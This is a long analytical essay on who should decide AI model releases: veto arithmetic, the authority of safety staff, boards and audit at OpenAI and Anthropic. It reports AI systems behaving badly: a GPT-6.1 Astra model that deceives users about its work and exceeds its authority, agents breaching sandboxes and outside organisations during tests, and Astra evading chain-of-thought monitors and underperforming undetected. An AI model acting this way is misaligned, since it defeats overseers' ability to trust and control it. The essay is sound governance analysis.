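A company can also give a veto to more than one overseer. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare organisations in which a project needs two approvals with organisations in which one is enough. Every reviewer in their model sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones, and the organisation's structure determines how those errors combine.

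Suppose two overseers each catch 80% of unsafe models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can block a release alone, the pair blocks 96% of unsafe models, because both miss only 4% (20% of 20%), and 19% of safe ones, because both pass 81% (90% of 90%). If both must agree to block a release, they block 64% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones.

| Who can block a release | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked |
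|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% |
| Two, only if they agree | 64% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |

The two rules for a pair give different results only when the overseers disagree. If 50 of 1,000 proposed launches were unsafe, the overseers would disagree about 16 of the unsafe models and 171 of the safe ones. Blocking all of these makes sense if releasing an unsafe model does at least 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but much harder if the model's worst fault is giving bad tax advice.

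Each additional veto helps less than the one before. A third overseer catches another 3.2% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks another 8.1% of safe ones. In their later paper *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz work out how large such organisations should be by weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

All of these gains depend on the overseers making different mistakes. If the safety chief and the board committee read the same test report and do what it recommends, they will always make the same decision. Together they will catch 80% of unsafe models and block 10% of safe ones, just as one of them would alone, whether either can block a model alone or both must agree.

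Two overseers who share some of their evidence can be worse than one. Suppose the shared test fails to detect the danger in 15% of unsafe models, perhaps because the testers didn't prompt the model skilfully enough, so no one who relies on the test can catch them. If each overseer still catches 80% of unsafe models overall and their other mistakes are independent, a second veto raises the catch rate only to about 85%, instead of the 96% it would reach if all their mistakes were independent. If they also misjudge safe models independently, the pair still wrongly blocks 19% of them. The company gets nearly all of the extra delay that a fully independent second overseer would bring, but less than a third of the extra protection. A second overseer who uses a different test would be more useful than one who has a different job title but relies on the same test.

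Overseers may be less careful when they know that someone else will also check the work. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers set looser standards when a project needs two approvals than when one is enough. In the model by Garfagnini and colleagues, an agent who leans towards acceptance votes less cautiously when the principal must also vote yes. If two overseers each relaxed enough to catch only 55% of unsafe models, together they would catch about 80%, no more than one careful overseer working alone.

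### What the models leave out

In the delegation example, the right level of caution is whatever the board would choose if it knew the facts, so bias measures how far the staff disagree with the board, and the board may be wrong. Suppose directors want 0.2 less caution than the public would, and the staff want 0.05 more. From the public's point of view, the loss is 0.0025 if the board delegates to the staff and 0.04 if a fully informed board decides for itself. An independent check would then harm the public, because it would help the board get the lower level of caution it wants. People also disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a useful product, and no test can settle that disagreement.

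Squared error also treats too much caution and too little as equally bad. If too little caution were nine times as bad, a board deciding without the staff's information should choose 0.75 instead of 0.5, and its average loss would be 0.19. It should then delegate to staff who are too cautious by up to 0.43 or too lax by up to 0.14. A board worried about irreversible harm should therefore be much more willing to defer to someone who advises waiting than to someone who advises launching.

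A board also can't intervene later if a decision is irreversible. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent can start work without approval and the principal can stop it afterwards, though stopping it causes some loss. This could suit a model that the company offers as a service, but not one whose weights it has published.

The examples also assume that the board knows how likely each level of caution is to be right, or knows that an overseer catches 80% of unsafe models. Boards have no comparable figures for catastrophic risks from AI, because they would need a long record of launches and reliable knowledge of which ones were unsafe. A board can use the arithmetic to see which facts would change its decision, but it shouldn't use a figure like 0.29 as a threshold.

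In the delegation example the board also hears from only one informed party, but in the launch example two groups of testers disagree. Directors who want to defer to specialists must then decide which group to believe. They can ask what the dispute is about. If the groups disagree about how much the model would help someone make a weapon, a better test might settle it. If they agree on that but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, knowing more biology doesn't give either group a better claim than the board to decide.

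## How much authority do safety staff have, and how well have they used it?

Safety staff see test results before the chief executive or the board does, and they usually know best what the results mean, but their authority is limited. At OpenAI, they can advise against a launch, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. The value of their advice therefore depends on whether management follows it when that is expensive, and on what the staff can do when management doesn't.

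### What specialists can do that others can't

In the example of the disputed biology test, a director who reads a short summary learns the model's score, but a specialist can judge whether the test was any good. Few people outside the company could do that in ten days.

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued in early 2025 that the people closest to the technology know which fixes might help and which would backfire, and that they can act much faster than governments can legislate. An incident in September 2026 gives some idea of the speed required. An AI agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, and the company paused training on its most capable models. A committee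 of part-time directors could review such a pause afterwards, but it could hardly do the monitoring itself.

Specialists may also notice a danger before there is a model to test. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read these steps. OpenAI's researchers relied on chains of thought in 2026 to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. That summer, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, employees at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning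 people can't see. A generalist board would probably not have known to ask about these designs.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, although the model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete difficult tasks with less human help.

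Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become more deceptive and exceeded its authority more often. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted a statement from Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

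Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. A model that asks permission at every obstacle is little use for long tasks, while one that never asks may do things its user would have forbidden. Specialists can measure both tendencies, but Jain's expertise can't fully settle how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return for persistence, because that is partly a question of values.

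None of the accounts establishes who made the decision. Mint attributes it to "the company". Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model because of concerns "voiced by its researchers", so the warning came from staff. Jain announced and explained the outcome but didn't claim to have had a veto.

OpenAI's written rules narrow the possibilities only a little. The Preparedness Framework would have left the decision to Altman or a delegate, but it covers only three kinds of capability. A model can lie about its work without crossing a threshold in any of them, so management may have handled the case under some other procedure. The SSC could also have halted the release, since its power to do so doesn't depend on those thresholds, but neither Jain's statement nor the press coverage mentions the committee.

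The staff may still have had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, if Altman simply accepted their conclusion. But this case is weak evidence of that, because management had its own reasons to agree. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an assistant that misreports its work. A better test of staff authority would be a decision about a profitable model that pleases its users but endangers other people.

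Holding the model back lost OpenAI a launch and some customers' goodwill. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it, because a competitor with the same test results might launch. He also reports that OpenAI will build future versions on the same base model. The company therefore kept most of what it had paid for in training.

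In August, the month before, OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the predecessor model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so the concerns delayed the launch but did not prevent it.

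It is hard to judge from outside how demanding the standard was, because Jain's public remarks didn't include the scores or the pass mark. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. On the day OpenAI shelved the newer model, as Jackson points out, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The decision could therefore reflect a demanding standard or a model that was obviously worse than the one already on sale.

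### Reorganising the safety teams

Management can also weaken safety staff without overruling them on a launch. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, spreading its members across other research groups.

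Leike explained on X that he was resigning after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaints were about priorities and resources, not about Altman rejecting a recommendation on a particular model. Control over a protected budget might have given his team more computing power, but a right to veto releases would not have.

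OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable systems, in October 2024, and broke up its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The largest reorganisation came that July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Jain took over on an interim basis.

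There is a reasonable case for combining the teams. Whether a model asks permission often enough depends on how researchers train it, and safety staff who work alongside them can correct the problem early. A separate safety team may not find it until shortly before launch. But the merger makes one executive responsible for both research progress and warnings about it. In terms of the three lines model, it moves the people who should challenge the work closer to the people who do it.

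The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the two accounts differ less than the headlines did: senior staff within existing teams now lead the work on separate risks, such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI said that its leaders in each area report to Jain.

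Constantin is concerned that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, and that the Safety Advisory Group exists to bring the evidence together. In the launch example, someone has to combine a disputed biology result with evidence about filters and the security of the model's weights. A good head of safety could do that without a separate team, but the post would then become a bottleneck, and someone new had only just taken it over.

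OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reported break-up, so these changes don't prove that the work got worse. But they do show how much the staff's position depends on management, which can redraw reporting lines, move people and reassign computing power. Aleksander Madry, for example, led the Preparedness team from 2023 until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. He left in May 2026. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he returned in October at the request of the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to work on safety and on how the pace of progress should affect OpenAI's strategy. Pachocki evidently wanted a specialist's judgement, but management chose when to ask for it.

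### Resigning and speaking out

An employee who loses an argument over safety can leave and explain why, as David Robinson did when he quit OpenAI in October 2026. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear.

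In a statement that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduced, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. But Robinson's complaint was broader, since a company can stop individual launches and still rely on finding faults after they have caused trouble.

Anthropic has had similar departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was, inside the company and beyond it, to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Staff who stayed may see the same facts differently, but these resignations suggest that the dissatisfaction isn't limited to OpenAI.

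Resigning gets attention, but someone who leaves can no longer see new test results or argue about the next launch, and the company can hire a replacement who is more comfortable with its approach. If the most worried people keep leaving, the staff's advice becomes less cautious even if management changes no rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

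### Whistleblowing and the three dismissals

Staff who stay can report a danger to the authorities. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they make certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Those who can receive the reports include the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter.

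A tester who believed that managers had hidden the unfavourable biology result could use either route, but neither is likely to stop a launch due in ten days. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine but cannot block the model's release, and a quarterly report may reach the directors only after customers have been using the model for weeks. The protection also doesn't cover an essay in a magazine or, in general, a conversation with an outside researcher.

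Such conversations were at issue when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Balesni had shared his proposal on readable reasoning with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar one. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal and removed company secrets first. Korbak had dealt with Greenblatt as part of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. On September 1, a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators asked to see the researchers' private messages.

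OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Some had set messages on the Signal app to disappear, which Korbak calls ordinary security practice. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she herself reported the last time she opened it. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

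Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence concerns the secrets OpenAI was trying to protect. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from giving away its designs, and a leaked design could help a less careful company. But the dismissals may deter other staff whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable, because an employee who doesn't know which conversations the company permits will probably avoid all of them. He wants developers to write down how staff may deal with auditors, which would also make real breaches easier to identify.

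The researchers could reach people with authority inside the company and persuade some of them, but they could not require a decision. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive in August. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. After the dismissals, the three researchers wrote to the board, urging it to work with outside safety organisations.

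### Acting together

Employees are harder to ignore or dismiss when they act as a group. In July 2026, staff from several major developers, including Wang, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Two months later, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research.

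The letter may have helped to make that position respectable, but it can't have been the only cause, because the details of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation both became public in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times, the executives' endorsement followed Coxon's warning. The signatories also asked every company to slow down, which avoided asking their own employers to fall behind competitors. That makes the letter easier for a chief executive to support, but it leaves each company free to decide how to apply it to its next model.

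The Brookings commentary gives a reason to expect more from collective action. It argues that AI researchers have unusual power over management because so few people can do their work. An accomplished technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but leading researchers still received pay packages of $5 million a year or more. Because a developer can't replace such people quickly, the commentary concludes that losing them could be fatal to an AI company, though not to most technology firms.

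He acknowledges that no employee may be able to stop a release alone, that company leaders control the enormous budgets for training, and that others will replace those who resign. His argument is also weaker when applied to safety, because the scarcest researchers are those who make models more capable, and they aren't necessarily the people who test for danger. A threat by the biology testers to resign would matter much more if the engineers training the next model joined them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers during a public argument about safety, which suggests that their scarcity gave them little protection.

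Researchers do not always use their power in favour of caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave in large numbers unless it reinstated him. Researchers' bargaining power also depends on their scarcity, so it may fade if AI systems take over more of the research, as developers hope.

Two suggestions published by Brookings aim to make staff influence less dependent on threats. Employees could elect a representative to the board, or form a council with a right to advise executives. Either arrangement could let staff be heard before a decision, which is more useful than sending a letter afterwards. But an elected representative would answer to all employees, most of whom don't work on safety and many of whom may want a launch to go ahead.

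### The case against specialist control

If safety staff had the final decision, they would be checking the people who hire them, set their pay and can dismiss them. Many also own shares in the company, so they lose money if a delay lowers its value, although a disaster could cost them much more. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI removed the terms. The company said it had never taken back any vested equity, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

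Giving safety staff secure contracts and a protected budget would reduce this dependence, but it would do less about their shared outlook. Frontier safety is a small field whose members move between the same few employers. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon worked at both. People in the field have read much of the same research and learned many of the same testing methods. If they all underestimate one kind of danger, adding another reviewer from the same background won't help much, just as a second veto adds little when both overseers rely on the same test.

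Robinson criticized a culture that begins with optimism about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to bring in safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Those experts would know little about language models at first, but they are used to asking what happens when a safeguard fails and adding another in case it does.

The strongest evidence against specialist control is that several breaches of outside organisations in 2026 happened during evaluations run by the developers' own specialists or contractors. Before one of these, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs and advised that the test could continue. Anthropic disclosed in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. The people responsible knew more about the models than any director did, and were running the tests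 to find out what the models could do, but they still failed to keep the models contained.

This evidence has limits too. Outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended harmlessly, so they can't calculate a failure rate. Management sets the deadlines and resources for testing, so it may share the blame. No generalist or outside body prevented these breaches either. Specialists later helped to reconstruct what had happened, which few other people could have done.

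The breaches expose a weakness in treating safety staff purely as a check on others. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems is hazardous, and the testers take that risk on the company's behalf. The three lines model would put them in the first line for that work, even if they belong in the second when they advise on a launch. OpenAI has since required its engineers to use stronger guardrails in testing, but someone must still judge whether those guardrails are adequate for a particular test. That person should not be the one who designed the test or whose launch depends on the result.

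## Can a board overrule management on safety, and does it need AI experts?

A board has the legal power to overrule its chief executive, and a committee of OpenAI's board has used that power to ask the company to delay models. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within four days. To overrule management and make the decision last, directors need accurate information and enough support from staff and investors. AI expertise helps only partly with the information.

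### What generalist directors contribute

Some release decisions depend on interests that no safety test measures. With GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, someone had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour customers and bystanders should tolerate in exchange for a more persistent model. Boards make similar judgements about other products. They can also consider how a delay would harm the people waiting for the model, which isn't the safety staff's job.

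Generalists also come from outside the small field of AI safety, so they are less likely to share its blind spots. A lawyer or a retired general may ask a question that the testers thought too basic to ask, such as what happens if the filter stops working. But the question is only useful if the director can tell whether a confident answer is a good one.

The board can also replace the chief executive, which neither the safety staff nor an outside evaluator can do. A board made up entirely of AI researchers would have the same power, but replacing a chief executive involves finding a successor, reassuring investors and keeping the staff. People with experience in business and law are more likely to have done this before.

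Some directors who count as generalists know a lot about a particular kind of harm. Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), used to lead US Cyber Command. He isn't an AI researcher, but he probably knows more about what a serious cyberattack can do than most people who train models.

The usual objection to relying on boards, made by Schuett, is that part-time directors get their information from management. Putting an AI expert on the board solves only part of this problem. A professor of machine learning might notice that a biology test in a report was poor, but would have no way of knowing that another test had been left out.

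### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

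Investors had no vote, but they put heavy pressure on the board to bring Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Most of OpenAI's employees, even Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft's offer let staff leave together and continue much the same work.

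On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair.

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

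The summary is more critical of how the directors handled the dismissal. They acted quickly, gave key stakeholders no warning, and did not carry out a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease problems inside management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor added that the review had found they acted in good faith. OODA Loop also noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. The public therefore has only a summary from a board that had just endorsed Altman's return.

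Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes several times, which made it practically impossible to know how well those processes worked. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection. Taylor responded by pointing to the review.

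Toner's account doesn't necessarily contradict the review. The directors may have had no particular dangerous product in mind when they dismissed Altman, but they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't trust what he told them about safety processes. A loss of trust could therefore matter for safety even if no safety dispute had caused it.

### What the dismissal reveals about boards

The dismissal is good evidence that a board with formal authority can still be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors refuse to accept. It is much weaker evidence about a board's power to stop an unsafe model. Employees had heard only a vague complaint about candour, which gave them little reason to side with directors whom most of them hardly knew. They might have reacted differently to a published test result showing that a model could help someone make a weapon. Nobody knows what would happen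 in that case, because no board has publicly tried to stop a model that its chief executive wanted to launch.

The old board had plenty of AI expertise. Sutskever was one of the best-known researchers in the field, and Toner was an AI policy researcher. But the directors lacked a documented case, a successor the staff would accept, and an estimate of how investors would respond. An experienced corporate lawyer or former chief executive might have warned them about all three gaps.

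Dismissing the chief executive is also a drastic way to resolve a disagreement about safety. In the launch example, a six-week wait for a better biology test would be easier for staff to accept than the loss of their leader, which OpenAI's directors asked staff to accept in November 2023. A board that can delay a single model can act on smaller concerns, with much less risk to its own position.

### How OpenAI's safety committee gained independence

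OpenAI rebuilt its board mostly with generalists. In March 2024 it added three new directors, none of whom was an AI researcher: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasised their experience in leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation.

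The SSC followed in May, shortly after Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of the Superalignment team, resigned. Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman. Nakasone joined in June. Fortune (2024) commented that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes.

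Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee in August. OpenAI (2024) described his work as focused mainly on AI safety and on how well models withstand attempts to make them fail. He knew from his own research how safeguards can fail, because his team had shown in 2023 that an automated method could get around those of large language models.

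After the 90 days, the committee recommended changes to its own structure. Altman left in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Kolter became chair. The Decoder listed D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, so the committee's original technical leaders were gone too. Senior management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee's membership had become more independent, but the committee still relied on management for much of its information.

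For two years Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher. The other directors in such a group will probably follow the specialist on technical questions, which gives that person most of the real authority. They may not realise when the specialist is wrong.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the committee a second AI researcher, so its other members may now hear two informed opinions that differ. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

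A second specialist doesn't double the range of expertise. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), serving until 2024. Two of the leading companies have turned to the same person for independent oversight, which suggests that few people have both the knowledge and the standing to do it.

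### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

In November 2025 Kolter told reporters that the SSC could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune, 2025). The public learned of the committee's two formal requests for a delay only when he testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority (Not For Private Gain).

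This is the best available evidence that a board committee can overrule a frontier developer's management on safety. Kolter was testifying in court, which makes his account more credible than a press statement, though he was describing his own committee. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed as a result. It is also unclear whether management did not resist because it accepted the committee's authority even when that was expensive, or because the committee asked only for short delays that cost little.

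The committee's role in the release of GPT-6 Astra is unclear. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we" had delayed parts of the model's development and release and believed its safeguards were sufficient. A spokesperson quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) attributed the delay to the pause after the attack on Hugging Face and to extra time spent on safety. OpenAI's statements don't mention the SSC, so the committee may have formally approved the release, demanded changes, or only received a briefing.

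The release did raise a question that a committee of generalists would have found hard to answer alone. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage.

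Any careful director could see from these findings that Astra might have received fewer flags because it was better at hiding misbehaviour, rather than because it behaved better. OpenAI points out that the evasion occurred largely in tests where it had instructed the model to evade, and that its other tests also found Astra more likely to respect security restrictions. Generalist directors could have raised the concern, but they would have needed a specialist to judge whether this answer is reassuring, because that depends on how the tests worked and whether Astra could have recognised them as tests.

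### Who sits on the boards

The table compares the backgrounds of directors and trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts people as AI researchers only if they have made their careers in technical AI research.

| Body | AI researchers | Other members' backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board before the dismissal, November 2023 | Sutskever, also the company's chief scientist | Two executives, two technology entrepreneurs, an AI policy researcher |
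| OpenAI's board, March 2024 | None | Technology companies, economics, law, medicine and philanthropy |
| OpenAI's SSC after Christiano's appointment, assuming no other changes | Kolter and Christiano | A technology chief executive, a retired general, a corporate lawyer |
| Anthropic's board, spring 2026 | Dario Amodei, also the chief executive | Anthropic's president, venture capital, software, streaming, corporate finance and government, pharmaceuticals |
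| Anthropic's trustees, mid-2025 | None | Global health, anti-poverty work, effective altruism, national security |

Anthropic's trustees have mostly appointed experienced business leaders to the company's board. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. In 2026 the trust added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's experience may be especially relevant because drug companies must satisfy an outside regulator before selling a new product.

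A defender of this choice could say that Anthropic already employs plenty of AI experts, and that its board needs people who can tell when an executive is being evasive. But the choice leaves the chief executive as the board's leading authority on AI. If Amodei told the other directors that the disputed biology test was worthless, none of them would be well placed to contradict him from their own knowledge.

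The trustees are no better placed to fill that gap. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who studied Anthropic's prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this might help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Generalist directors can have conflicts of interest too. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has appointed two more, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain found that both run businesses that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Customers want reliable models, but they may also want new ones soon.

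### Internal audit

If the main problem is that executives filter what directors hear, the board needs a second source of information. Schuett argues that internal audit could provide it.

He gives four reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead its board. The company may not have tested for a particular danger. Results from the laboratory may not hold in ordinary use. The people who ran the tests may also have built the model, which gives them a reason to play down bad results. And most tests record only what a model does, so they could fail if the model learned to behave well only during tests. Auditors could check how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem too convenient. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or complies only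 as a formality.

Auditors don't need to be AI researchers to do some of this. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally. But Not For Private Gain points out that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that the monitors reading its models' reasoning had not covered the evaluations involved. An ordinary IT auditor with a list of the company's evaluations could have asked which ones were monitored.

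The same incident also shows where such an auditor would struggle. In May, staff noticed that agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating through an improvised message board, but they didn't understand what this meant. An auditor with less technical knowledge than they had might have recorded the problem without seeing how serious it was.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But fraud is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability nobody has seen before, so the benefits may not carry over fully. He does not claim that internal audit would have prevented the events of November 2023. It might have given the directors documented findings about the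 safety processes, which would have been easier to defend to staff than a complaint about candour.

A board that receives separate reports from risk managers, auditors and outside evaluators can develop "assurance fatigue", especially if nobody coordinates the reports. Directors with a few hours to prepare for a meeting may then read only the summaries.

### Hearing from safety staff directly

A simpler option is for directors to meet the safety staff without executives in the room. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet internal auditors separately from management. A safety committee could do the same with the people who test models. In the launch example, it could ask both groups of testers what they disagreed about, what they had left out of the report, and whether anyone had asked them to change it. The directors might learn more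 from an hour of this than from another summary, and they could do it within ten days.

These meetings should be regular. If a director asks to see a tester only when something has gone wrong, the chief executive will know who has been talking to the board. Even with regular meetings, the tester's career still depends on management. Mikita Balesni had discussed his proposal with a member of OpenAI's board weeks before the company dismissed him. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, other employees may conclude that knowing a director won't protect them.

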